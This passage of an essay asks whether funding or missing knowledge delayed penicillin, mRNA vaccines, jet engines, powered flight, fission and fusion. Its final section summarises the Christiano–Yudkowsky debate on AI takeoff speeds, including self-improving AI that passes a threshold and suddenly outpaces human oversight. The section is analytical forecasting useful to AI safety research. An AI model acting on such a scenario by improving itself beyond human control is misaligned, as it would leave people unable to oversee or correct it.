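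A large grant to Fleming in 1930 would have had to pay for several more years of chemistry, perhaps including a better way of drying penicillin. A determined team might have matched Oxford's results by the middle of the decade. By the late 1930s the method was within reach for very little money, but few people thought it worth trying. Money was clearly the main constraint after the mouse test, when the drug worked but nobody could make enough of it. That stage lasted about three years, so funding factories earlier could not have saved ten years.

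### mRNA and the immune system

An mRNA vaccine contains instructions for making one protein from a virus. Cells follow the instructions, and the immune system learns to recognise the protein. By 1978, researchers had used fatty bubbles to carry mRNA into cells, but Bunk's *The beginnings of mRNA* explains that few of them thought of it as a medicine, partly because nobody could yet make it in a laboratory. Researchers learned to make it in the 1980s. In 1990, a group that included Robert Malone and Philip Felgner injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, and the muscles made the proteins it encoded.

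Viruses also bring RNA into cells, so cells have sensors that treat foreign RNA as a sign of infection. Injected mRNA set off these sensors, which caused inflammation and made cells produce less protein. A larger dose therefore did more harm without reliably producing much more protein. Snodin and Kinniment describe how deadly side effects in animals stalled the field in the mid-1990s. Funders came to see mRNA as a dead end, especially since DNA treatments looked more promising.

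Katalin Karikó, a biochemist at the University of Pennsylvania, kept working on mRNA even though funders repeatedly turned down her grant applications and the university demoted her in 1995. She later teamed up with the immunologist Drew Weissman, and in 2005 they reported a solution. Replacing uridine, one of RNA's four building blocks (nucleosides), with a slightly different version that also occurs naturally made the immune system's sensors react much less.

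These years are the best evidence that a shortage of funding delayed mRNA vaccines. The obstacle was known, researchers could already make modified RNA, and hardly anyone was looking for a solution. If one group had a 10% chance of finding it each year, it would need ten years on average. Four independent groups, each with the same odds, would have a 34% chance each year and would need about three years. The real odds are unknown, and funders also turned down many now forgotten ideas that never worked.

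The modification seems to have mattered. In 2021 the German company CureVac tested a Covid vaccine made with unmodified mRNA and found it 48% effective, compared with about 95% in the main trials of the two successful mRNA vaccines. CureVac also used a lower dose and ran its trial when newer variants of the virus were spreading, so the modification may not explain the whole difference.

The think tank IFP argues that some of the delay came after discoveries had been made, because few people knew about them. In its view, this hindered other researchers and made it harder for Karikó and Weissman to bring their work to market. Extra grants would have shortened this part of the delay only if they had also drawn attention to the results.

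### Getting mRNA into cells

Harmless mRNA still had to get inside cells, and it is a long, fragile molecule that enzymes in the body quickly destroy. Lipid nanoparticles, which are tiny balls of fats, solved this problem. Some of these fats carry a positive charge in acid, which lets them hold the negatively charged mRNA during manufacture. In the blood they are almost neutral, which makes them less toxic. Once a cell takes in the particle, the acid around it restores the charge and helps the mRNA escape.

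Robert Langer, one of the founders of this field, enclosed molecules like RNA in polymer particles in 1976. ASBMB's *The perfect storm* quotes him saying that his first nine grant applications failed, so money was sometimes short here too. But by the 2000s drug companies were spending heavily on nanoparticles for another purpose, delivering short pieces of RNA that switch genes off. The first such drug won approval in 2018, a year after clinical evidence emerged that nanoparticles also worked well for an mRNA vaccine.

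A lack of funding explains at most part of the 15-year gap between Karikó and Weissman's paper and the pandemic. For most of that time the carrier was not good enough, although companies had strong commercial reasons to improve it. Moderna, an American company founded in 2010 to develop mRNA medicines, had raised more than $2 billion by the end of 2018 despite having no product to sell.

A Covid vaccine also required knowing how to hold the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells, in the right shape. The spike changes shape during entry, and a vaccine works best if it shows the immune system the earlier shape. Researchers studying MERS, which is caused by another coronavirus, reported in 2017 that changing two of the spike's building blocks held it in that shape. When Chinese scientists published the new virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, vaccine designers could make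 the same change immediately.

### The money of 2020

The US government gave Moderna nearly $1 billion in research aid and agreed to pay up to $1.5 billion for 100 million doses, according to *Rethinking Innovation in Drugs*. It also supported the clinical trials (Morten, 2023, *The NIH-Moderna Vaccine*). The promise to buy doses let companies build up production before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines in less than a year.

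*Rethinking Innovation in Drugs* also cites an estimate of $31.9 billion in public money for mRNA vaccines. Most of that bought finished doses during the pandemic. Governments spent only about $337 million in the three decades before it, so the total is a poor measure of how well they had funded the earlier research.

Pfizer's vaccine helps separate the effect of research funding from that of expected payoff. Pfizer took no American research money but had a government order worth $1.95 billion if the vaccine succeeded. Its vaccine, developed with the German company BioNTech, won authorisation a week before Moderna's. For a company as rich as Pfizer, a guaranteed buyer may have been enough, whereas Moderna probably needed help with the costs. The comparison is imperfect because BioNTech had up to €375 million from the German government.

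The Covid vaccine trials went faster partly because of money and partly because Covid was so common. Enough volunteers caught it within months to show whether the vaccines worked. With the same budget, trials of a vaccine for a rare disease would have taken much longer.

If governments had spent this money in 2005, companies would have lacked a good way to carry mRNA into cells. The same spending in 2017 might have produced factories and an approved mRNA vaccine for another disease before the pandemic. Large-scale funding could therefore have saved perhaps three years, while modest research grants in the 1990s might have saved more.

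### Taking money away

Later US funding cuts provide a test of what happens when money is withdrawn. In May 2025 the government cancelled Moderna's funding for a bird flu vaccine. Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026) puts that funding at $766 million. On 5 August the health department, HHS, announced that it was winding down another 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said the vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as Covid and flu. A few late-stage contracts continued, and the decision did not affect other uses of mRNA.

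Marty Makary, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gave a different reason. In BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026), he argued that the companies had made over $50 billion from Covid vaccines and could pay for their own research. If he was right, private money should have replaced most of what the government withdrew.

The cancelled funding for Moderna's bird flu vaccine was replaced, but only slowly and in part. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership, offered up to $54.3 million, about 7% of the cancelled amount. A trial of about 4,000 adults began in April 2026, and HealthDay's *Moderna Starts Large Bird Flu Study Despite Earlier HHS Funding Loss* (2026) attributes its delay to the cut. Weissman told Undark that private funding had made up very little of the overall loss.

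Moderna's research spending also fell, from $4.5 billion in 2024 to $3.1 billion in 2025, and its chief executive said it did not plan new late-stage vaccine trials. But Fierce Biotech's *Moderna R&D spend shrunk 31% in 2025 amid major pipeline reorg* (2026) links the fall partly to large trials ending. Moderna's revenue also dropped by 42% in 2025.

The expected payoff from mRNA vaccines had also changed. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, then reversed itself about a week later. Moderna put some planned research on hold. NPR's *FDA weighs a new kind of flu shot based on technology* (2026) quotes Jeff Coller, an RNA researcher at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that the refusal and the funding cuts together had scared investors away from smaller companies. The effect of losing the grants is therefore hard to separate from the effect of fear that regulators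 would keep finished vaccines off the market.

Even so, the FDA approved the flu vaccine on 5 August 2026, exactly a year after the cuts. Later that month, Moderna and Merck announced that their mRNA treatment for melanoma, a skin cancer, had succeeded in a trial of 1,137 patients. The companies make each patient's treatment individually, based on the genetic sequence of the tumour. According to Moderna (2026), adding it to a standard drug cut the risk of recurrence or death by 42%.

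*Cancer vaccine win restores Wall Street's faith in Moderna* (Alvarado and Fidler, 2026) reports that the company gained $45 billion in market value in a day after the trial result. In September it raised about $2.6 billion by issuing notes that investors can convert into shares. Money followed evidence that the technology worked, as the readiness view predicts. But most of the budget for the earlier research came before the trial result, so the result doesn't show that Moderna could have reached that point without funding.

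In BioSpace's *After a brief storm of political headwinds, mRNA is back* (2026), Coller concludes that "science won". But companies had finished most of the work behind the flu vaccine before the government's cuts, and the cancelled projects did not include the melanoma treatment. The cuts would affect new vaccines mainly by keeping trials from starting, and by late 2026 it was too early to count the missing trials.

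Some remaining problems are scientific. BioNTech stopped a bowel cancer trial in August 2026 because it was unlikely to succeed, and Moderna's norovirus vaccine missed its target for early success. Coller says researchers are good at getting mRNA into the liver but still struggle with other organs, including the brain. A technology can be ready for one use but not another, so restoring the vaccine grants would do little for a brain cancer treatment that cannot reach the brain.

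### Whittle's jet engine

Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930. The Air Ministry declined to fund it, and the patent lapsed in 1935 because he couldn't afford the £5 renewal fee. Private investors backed him in 1936. His first engine ran in 1937, and a British jet aircraft flew in May 1941.

Officials had technical reasons to doubt the jet engine, so it isn't clear that a small grant would have saved ten years. A jet engine's turbine has to drive its own compressor, and only the power left over can push the aircraft. In a simplified example, a perfect turbine would produce 100 units of power and a perfect compressor would use 50. If both are 65% efficient, the turbine produces 65 units and the compressor needs 50 / 0.65, or about 77, so the engine can't keep itself running. At 80% efficiency, the turbine produces 80 units and the compressor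 needs 62.5, which leaves 17.5 to move the aircraft.

Compressors in 1930 were not good enough for a useful jet engine, though Whittle correctly expected them to improve. The turbine blades also needed alloys that could withstand great heat and force for long periods, and these arrived only around 1940. Early funding might have paid for better compressors and alloys, but it could not have bought a reliable engine straight away.

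Germany's jet programme gives some idea of what steadier support could achieve. Hans von Ohain began working on a jet engine for the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel in 1936, and one powered an aircraft in August 1939, almost two years before Whittle's did. Materials were still a problem five years later. German factories were short of nickel and chromium for heat-resistant alloys, and the country's main jet engine often lasted only 10 to 25 hours.

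## Flight, fission and fusion: how far was knowledge the missing piece?

Frank Whittle struggled to fund his jet engine, which also needed better compressors and alloys. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had a large government grant and an excellent engine, but his aeroplane crashed on both its launches in 1903. Nine days after the second crash, the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane they had paid for themselves.

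The table gives the same four kinds of date as for penicillin and mRNA vaccines. The fusion column is the most disputed, because nobody has yet built a fusion power station.

| | Powered flight | Nuclear fission | Nuclear fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Fixed wings with separate propulsion, 1799 | Chain reaction, 1933 | Reactor proposals, late 1940s |
| Last prerequisite | Control and reliable wing data, 1901–02 | Discovery of fission, December 1938 | Perhaps stronger magnets, 2021; some may still be missing |
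| Large sums of money | Langley's grant, 1898; armies, from about 1910 | 1942 | Public in the 1970s, private from 2021 |
| Acceleration | From 1908 | 1942–45 | In laboratories, 1970s to 1990s; no power station yet |

### Langley and the Wright brothers

In 1896 Langley flew an unpiloted steam-driven model for three-quarters of a mile. Two years later the War Department granted him $50,000 to build a version that could carry a person, according to Linda Hall Library's *Langley's Aerodrome*, and the Smithsonian added more. *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017) cites a David McCullough biography that puts the Wrights' total spending at less than $1,000. Their bicycle business paid for the work. That figure excludes four years of their own labour, but even with good wages for both men, the total would have been far below Langley's budget.

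Much of Langley's money went on the engine. Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley’s Feat—and Folly* reports that his contractor, Stephen Balzer, repeatedly missed deadlines in 1899 and 1900. Langley's assistant Charles Manly eventually got about 52 horsepower from an engine that weighed 125 pounds. The Wrights' mechanic built their engine in six weeks. It weighed about 180 pounds and, according to Jalopnik's *The 'Wright Flyer' Cost Less To Build Than A 2015 Camaro*, produced only 12 horsepower, so Langley's engine had roughly six times the power per pound. Yet both aircraft weighed about 750 pounds with a pilot, so the Wrights flew the same weight on less than a quarter of the power.

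The Wrights still needed a fairly light engine. If theirs had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower instead of 15, it would have weighed 720 pounds, nearly as much as the whole aircraft with its pilot. But by 1903 car makers had learned to build light petrol engines, and a good mechanic could make one that was just adequate.

According to The Henry Ford's *Wright Brothers*, the brothers expected little trouble with the engine or the wings and thought the unsolved problem was control. They were wrong about the wings. Their gliders of 1900 and 1901 produced less lift than they had calculated from the standard equation, which Hackaday's *The Wright Flyer* (2017) gives as

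lift = k × S × V² × C.

S is the wing's area, V is its speed through the air, and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. The constant k represents air pressure. With lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour, engineers had long used 0.005 for k, but the Wrights' own measurements gave about 0.0033. For a wing of 290 square feet at 20 miles per hour, with C at 0.5, the old constant gives 290 pounds of lift and the new one gives 191. If the glider and pilot together weigh 240 pounds, they will stay on the ground at that speed, even though the old constant predicts enough lift to fly.

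In late 1901 the Wright brothers measured the lift of many small model wings in a home-made wind tunnel and used the results to design their next glider. To control it, they twisted the wings so that one side produced more lift than the other, and added a movable rudder to stop the glider from swinging sideways. They made hundreds of practice glides in 1902, before they had an engine. Their best powered flight on 17 December 1903 covered 852 feet in 59 seconds.

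Langley had simply enlarged his model. Doubling every dimension of an aircraft multiplies its wing area by four and its weight by about eight, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice as much. *Langley Aerodrome A*, which reprints text from the National Air and Space Museum, calls the enlargement a grave error because the model's aerodynamics, structure and controls did not suit a full-sized machine. The model had also flown without a pilot, so Langley learned little from its success about how a person could steer.

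He may also have been unlucky. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *The Aerodrome* notes that the aircraft apparently caught on its catapult at the first attempt. In 1914 the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss got it to make short hops, but only after changing many parts and with eleven more years of experience to draw on. If a faithful copy flew under control, it would show that Langley's money had produced a working aeroplane and that a faulty launch had lost him the race. Without that evidence, the comparison is strong evidence against funding being the missing piece.

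Flight only partly supports the readiness explanation. The engine was new, but the Wrights' discoveries about control and lift needed no recent science or materials. Wind tunnels had existed since 1871, and somebody could have practised steering gliders decades earlier. The car industry's engines explain why powered flight came no earlier than about 1900, but not why so few people had worked seriously on control by then.

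### Armies as customers

By late 1905 the Wrights could stay in the air for more than half an hour. They then stopped flying for over two years while they looked for a buyer and hid their design from competitors. In February 1908 the US Army agreed to pay $25,000 for an aircraft that could carry two people at 40 miles per hour. That summer Wilbur Wright flew in public in France, and European builders saw how much better his controls were than theirs.

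The world speed record then rose from 48 miles per hour in August 1909 to 127 in September 1913, or about 27% a year. Races and newspaper prizes encouraged some of this progress, but armies, especially the French, soon became the most important customers.

The First World War raised British aircraft production from a few hundred in 1914 to more than 30,000 in 1918. Typical military aircraft flew at around 70 miles per hour at the start of the war, while good fighters, with much more powerful engines, reached about 130 by the end. The speed record had risen only to 171 by early 1920, about 5% a year, though there were no official record attempts during the war. Military demand therefore did more to bring ordinary aircraft up to the speed of the pre-war racers than to make the fastest aircraft faster.

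American builders knew at least as much as Europeans in 1908, but the US Army bought few aircraft before the First World War. By 1918 most American fighter pilots at the front were flying French or British machines. Builders with the same knowledge improved aircraft faster where governments were buying them. The Wrights' patent lawsuits also held back American rivals, and if those lawsuits caused most of the gap, the case that military demand sped up progress would be much weaker.

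### Fission before and after December 1938

In September 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus easily. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could trigger further reactions, and so on.

Whether such a chain grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each reaction that cause another. If k is 0.9, then 1,000 reactions lead to 900, then 810, and the chain dies out. If k is 2, one reaction leads to more than a thousand in the tenth generation.

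Szilard patented the idea but didn't know which element would work. He tried several without success, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, that there was no point in keeping it. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York had shown that each split released at least two neutrons on average.

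In 1935, engineers on even a huge project could not have designed a reactor, because they did not know what fuel it would need. A government could have stockpiled the right element only by luck. Fission is the clearest case so far of missing knowledge that a large engineering budget could not make up for.

However, a small research budget might have led to the discovery of fission sooner. In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split it without realising. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large fragments, but hardly anyone followed this up. Szilard considered hiring somebody to test the elements one by one, but other physicists showed little enthusiasm. If records showed that one of these people had planned the right chemical test and lacked only the money for it, the four-year delay would be evidence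 that funding mattered. The available evidence suggests that failing to suspect fission held them back more than a lack of equipment.

After 1938, how quickly people used the discovery depended on the war. In early 1940 the American government gave its first support, $6,000 for materials. Around the same time, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Britain that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, instead of many tons of ordinary uranium. Fear that Germany would get there first made this result urgent. Vannevar Bush's wartime research office expanded the work, and in 1942 the US Army took over what became the Manhattan Project. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor, with k at about 1.0006. The Army tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more that August.

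The project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money. Around nine-tenths of that went on producing uranium-235 and plutonium, the other possible bomb material. Nobody knew which production method would work, so the Army built plants for several at once. Suppose four methods each take two years to try and have an even chance of success. Trying them all at once gives a 94% chance that at least one works within two years, while trying them one at a time takes eight years to reach the same odds.

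Germany started with the same discovery, and its government began sponsoring research in 1939. But it spent roughly a thousandth as much as the United States and never achieved a chain reaction. By 1942 its officials had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, so low expectations and low funding went together. German physicists also contributed to the failure by wrongly rejecting graphite, which Fermi used successfully to slow neutrons. But with so much less funding, Germany probably would not have built a bomb by 1945 even with better knowledge.

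### What fusion requires

Fission splits heavy nuclei, while fusion joins light ones, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Snodin and Kinniment trace governments' belief in a fusion race to a false 1951 report of success, and suggest governments expected fusion to develop as quickly as fission had. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union worked on fusion in secret until 1958, when they published their research because the problem had proved so hard.

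Nuclei repel each other, so they have to move extremely fast to join. This requires a temperature of around 100 million degrees, at which the fuel is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. No solid container can hold it, so most researchers use magnetic fields, often in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak.

The plasma must also be dense enough for nuclei to meet often, and it must keep its heat long enough for the reactions to repay the energy spent on heating it. The British engineer John Lawson worked out this condition in 1955. For a deuterium–tritium plasma at about 170 million degrees, a simplified version is

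n × τ = 2 × 10²⁰ × Q / (Q + 5),

where n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre and τ, the confinement time, measures in seconds how slowly the plasma loses heat. Q is the fusion power divided by the heating power that people supply. The 5 appears because about a fifth of the fusion energy stays in the plasma and helps to heat it.

At Q = 1 the plasma produces as much power as its heaters supply. To heat itself without them, a plasma needs a certain product of density and confinement time. Q = 1 requires a sixth of that product, and Q = 10 requires two-thirds. At 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a typical density for a large tokamak, Q = 10 requires a confinement time of about 1.3 seconds. Laser fusion instead squeezes a tiny capsule of fuel to an enormous density for less than a billionth of a second.

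To work as a power station, a fusion machine that reaches Q = 10 must also turn its heat into electricity, power its own magnets and heaters, and survive years of neutron bombardment.

### A plan with dates and prices

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) described five possible programmes, each leading to a demonstration power station, and gave dates and costs for them. The costs are in 1978 dollars and are counted from 1978.

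| Programme | Demonstration plant | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steady basic research | Possibly never | Not given |
| Moderately expanding | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going slowly would not have saved money, because the laboratories would have had to pay staff and run machines for more years. Only the fastest programme cost much more in total.

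The government followed none of these programmes for long. Congress passed a law in 1980 for a 20-year, $20 billion effort, but the energy crisis was ending and nobody carried it out. The annual figures in Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002* add up to about $2.5 billion of spending on magnetic fusion from 1978 to 1985, in 1978 dollars, against roughly $4.8 billion in the aggressive plan. Spending in 1985 was about $280 million, while the aggressive plan called for $686 million and even the moderate one called for $415 million.

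### Was fusion starved of money?

Stephen Dean, who chaired the committee behind the 1976 fusion plan, makes a good case that a lack of funding held fusion back. In *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004), he writes that Congress cut the budget from $365 million in 1995 to $225 million in 1997 and had the country's largest tokamak shut down. The government never built the Compact Ignition Tokamak, which a review panel had supported in 1990. Dean thinks it would probably have produced a self-heating plasma by 2004.

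The growth in funding during the 1970s also supports him. After inflation, the American magnetic fusion budget rose nearly sevenfold between 1972 and 1977. Large tokamaks followed in the United States, Europe and Japan. Nuclear News (2002) reports that the fusion power produced in laboratories grew 100-million-fold in 20 years, or about 2.5-fold a year, to more than 10 million watts by the mid-1990s. Researchers probably could not have done this without the new machines, which took years to build and kept producing results after budgets began to fall.

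But the 1976 plan listed physics and engineering results alongside funding as things that would set the pace, and its dates assumed that each machine would perform well enough to justify the next. Around 1980, physicists found that heating a tokamak more strongly made it lose heat faster. In 1982, a German team unexpectedly discovered a way of running one, now called H-mode, that roughly doubled the confinement time. The planners could not have designed for either result. A defender of the funding view can reply that expensive experiments produced both discoveries, so more money might have brought them sooner.

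American cuts also can't explain the whole delay, since by the plan's estimate the United States accounted for only about a third of the world's fusion effort. The Joint European Torus in England kept running, and in 1997 produced 16 million watts of fusion power from 24 million watts of heating, a Q of about 0.67. No country that kept up its tokamak research built a fusion power station either, although none spent at the rate of the aggressive American plan.

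### Laser fusion had the money

Laser fusion provides a rough test, because its American budget came from the nuclear weapons programme and, Dean says, fared considerably better. The National Ignition Facility in California cost $3.5 billion. In 2004 Dean gave around 2010 as its target date for ignition, the point at which fusion heats the fuel enough to sustain a burst of further reactions. On 5 December 2022, about twelve years late, the facility first got more fusion energy out of a capsule than its lasers had delivered, with 3.15 megajoules released from 2.05 megajoules of laser light.

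The facility's later progress came with almost no increase in laser energy. *Igniting the future*, a summary by the Polish plasma physics institute IFPiLM, reports that similar pulses produced 3.88 megajoules in July 2023 and 5.0 in February 2025. The current record, set in April 2025, is 8.6 megajoules from a 2.08-megajoule pulse. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, attributes that jump to a better-made target and improved delivery of the laser light.

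A Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), describes one improvement to a fusion fuel capsule. The capsule's carbon shell contains a little tungsten, which shields the fuel from X-rays. Researchers had put the tungsten in a layer with sharp edges, which simulations showed could make the shell mix with the fuel. Replacing the sharp edges with gradual ones raised the output to as much as 2.2 times that of the closest comparable shot.

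So a generous budget bought the laser, but researchers still had to learn how to use it. This is strong evidence that money alone was not enough, though the budget also paid for the years of failed shots they learned from. The lasers still use far more electricity than the fusion reactions release.

### Stronger magnets

The strength of a tokamak's magnetic field limits how much plasma pressure the machine can hold. If the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same, fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the field. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, has a field of 5.3 tesla at the centre of its plasma. SPARC, a much smaller American machine, will have a field of 12.2 tesla. By this rule, SPARC could produce about 28 times as much fusion power per cubic metre as ITER (12.2 / 5.3 to the fourth power).

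SPARC's magnets use the ceramic superconductors whose discovery in 1986 started the run of temperature records in Grace's study. These materials are brittle, and manufacturers took decades to turn them into long, flexible tapes. No budget in 1976 could have bought such a magnet. But copper magnets can also produce strong fields for short periods, so the new tapes matter more for a power station than for a first demonstration of Q above 1.

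Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, successfully tested a large prototype magnet in 2021. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, writes that this success unlocked a $1.8 billion funding round. He works for CFS, but it is clear that most of the money came after the magnet worked. Earlier investors had paid for the prototype, so funding mattered at that stage too. CFS raised another $1 billion in July 2026, bringing its total to about $4 billion. The company estimates that it has raised about 30% of all the money ever invested in the fusion industry (ABC Money, *Hyundai Motor Commonwealth Fusion Investment*, 2026), which would put the industry's total at around $13 billion.

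The expected payoff has risen too. Google and the Italian energy company Eni have agreed to buy more than half the output of CFS's first planned power station, in Virginia. This makes it harder to attribute the investment boom to the magnets alone.

### The leading machines in late 2026

SPARC is nearly complete. CFS's chief scientist said the company would switch it on in 2027 and connect the Virginia plant to the grid in the early 2030s (Khaleej Times, *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan's Fujikura*, 2026). CFS designed SPARC to exceed Q = 10, which should leave a wide margin for reaching Q = 1. Other companies are at an earlier stage. Pacific Fusion, for example, broke ground on its New Mexico research campus in August 2026, according to the US nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026).

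ITER's engineers lowered the seventh of nine sections of its core into place on 25 and 26 November 2026. CHIP's *Tak wygląda budowa jednego z najważniejszych reaktorów jądrowych świata* (2026) reports that assembly is about six months ahead of a schedule set in 2024. But research will not begin until 2034, and experiments with deuterium and tritium will not begin until 2039. Even then, ITER will not generate electricity. In 2023 engineers had to remove a section they had already installed, because its edges were out of shape and cooling pipes had cracked. Many of the world's richest governments have backed ITER, so its delays show that even a well-funded machine can be slow to build.

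Nobody has yet exposed a reactor's inner wall to years of the neutron bombardment expected in a fusion power station, or shown that a plant can make enough of its own tritium, which is extremely scarce in nature. The 1976 programme might have solved these problems sooner, since it included materials and fuel test facilities that the government never built, so a shortage of money probably delayed fusion by many years. The claim that more money would have produced a power station by 1998 is much less convincing, given the surprises in plasma physics and the wait for better magnets.

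SPARC's first results could change this judgement. If SPARC reaches Q = 1 soon after starting, using mostly the plasma physics of the 1990s, Dean's claim about the cancelled Compact Ignition Tokamak will look stronger, because that machine would also have relied on a strong magnetic field. If the plasma loses heat much faster than CFS predicts even though the magnets work, physicists were still missing something that the planners of 1976 had expected to know by the 1980s.

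## The dispute over whether AI progress follows investment or discovery

The Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor also come up often in a long argument about AI between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. Both expect AI to transform the world eventually, but they disagree about whether its progress will follow investment or whether a discovery could put one group far ahead of everyone else.

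In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that AI would probably go gradually from roughly human ability to far beyond it, with the whole economy speeding up along the way. Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this for several days in an online chat in September 2021, and other researchers joined in. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander (2022) summarised the dispute and noted that even Christiano gave a sudden change about a one-in-three chance.

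### Why a valuable field should improve smoothly

Christiano claims that useful inventions, in technology generally, usually take a lot of work. He is slightly less sure of his second claim, that larger expected returns draw more people into doing that work, which is close to Schmookler's premise that bigger markets attract more inventors.

Together they imply that big jumps should come from neglected fields. Suppose a field has 40 easy improvements available, each worth 1%. If nobody has looked for them, one good team could find them all and release a product 49% better. If 50 rival teams are looking, and each releases an improvement as soon as it finds one, the same gain arrives in 40 small steps. As Christiano puts it, a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first.

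In 2021 he guessed that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on research into computing hardware. He expected spending to reach trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, and companies to have made most of the easy improvements by then. He would be surprised to see research produce something worth far more than it cost, except in individual projects chosen as examples because they succeeded.

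Christiano thinks ideas matter, but that each new one matters less as a field grows. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is one of the most celebrated ideas in AI, but he estimated that an older design with continued improvements was only about a factor of three behind it. A larger computing budget can make up a gap of that size.

### What money may not buy

Yudkowsky agrees that inventions often take a lot of work, but disputes that more money always gets more of the right work done. He said that some projects need 20 people or even 200, but that core research teams often don't scale well past about 50. If so, a company with ten times the budget can buy ten times as many computers, but its output of good ideas may not grow as much.

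Yudkowsky also cited Apple, which he said could not find a replacement even 90% as good as Steve Jobs at any price. This is weak evidence, because he had heard the story second-hand and Apple's share price did very well under Jobs's successor.

Yudkowsky's argument about what investors know is better. Investors can only fund an approach they have heard of and believe in. The investor Peter Thiel uses the word "secrets" for important facts that people could discover but few know. If the path to powerful AI depends on a secret, one group could spend $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's view leaves almost no room for this. If investors reliably spotted valuable opportunities, he argues, companies would have had mRNA vaccine factories ready when the Covid pandemic began.

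Christiano overestimated competition in at least one case. He estimated that Nvidia's markup on its chips was about tenfold and expected competitors to reduce it, but Nvidia's profit margins rose in the AI boom that followed.

Yudkowsky also argues that some technologies have a threshold, as a nuclear reactor does when k, the number of further reactions that each reaction causes, passes 1. A chain that starts with 1,000 reactions dies out within 10,000 generations if k is 0.999, but if k is 1.001, only 0.2% higher, the last of those generations alone has about 22 million reactions. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves AI may behave in the same way, with little effect until it passes a threshold and then a sudden, very large one.

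Alexander found the comparison to a reactor confusing, because an AI has no equivalent of the neutrons that a reactor loses. Any AI that can keep finding improvements will eventually get better, so the important question is how long each improvement takes. Christiano expects AI to take over research gradually, starting with tools that save programmers a little time. In his illustration, AI's output doubles in a year while people do most of the research, then in six months, then in three, as AI takes over. Progress would accelerate dramatically, but people would have years of warning.

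Yudkowsky's favourite example of a threshold is human evolution. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, but chimpanzees have developed almost none of our technology. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a small change could make a huge difference to it. Alexander compares this to a company with brilliant products whose sales leap when it finally hires a sales department. AI companies are already trying hard to make their products useful, so they shouldn't miss such an easy gain for long. This is a good reply if the companies can tell which change would help. Otherwise, the change is one of Thiel's secrets, and progress could still jump when someone discovers it.

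### Why so few people worked on flight

Christiano pointed out that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had to get much better before it mattered, and he thinks this is closely related to why so few people were working on flight. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, suggested that the brothers may have known a secret, or that everyone may have known roughly where to look but also known that it wouldn't make them rich, so only enthusiasts tried. Christiano answered that the brothers did know some things that others didn't, but that an invention generally needs many such things to become valuable.

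The history partly supports both readings. The Wright brothers knew more about lift and control than Langley did, despite his much larger budget. But Langley was only one well-funded rival, and if twenty teams with his budget had been testing gliders in 1900, one of them might well have learned the same things.

The payoff was also small at first, as Christiano says, and the brothers struggled to find a buyer. But the War Department had already paid for Langley's attempt, so some officials could see what an aeroplane might be worth. Other people may have stayed away because they mistakenly thought flight was impossible, much as a mistaken belief about the chance of success held back penicillin.

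### Where a crowded field begins

A critic of Christiano's argument objected that its predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. Few people were working on aeroplanes in 1903, but plenty were working on balloons and airships. If a small company made a sudden breakthrough in AI tomorrow, a supporter of Christiano could say that AI was crowded but the company's technique was neglected. Calling a technique neglected because it produced a sudden breakthrough is circular, just as it is circular to call a field ready because it advanced.

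Christiano responds by defining the area of investment by task, regardless of technique. He would be surprised if a neglected technique suddenly overtook the best existing one at a task people care about a lot, even one as broad as making money. He accepts that this sometimes happens, but thinks it accounts for a small share of progress. Defining the area by task largely answers the objection, because one can choose a task and measure the spending on it before any breakthrough.

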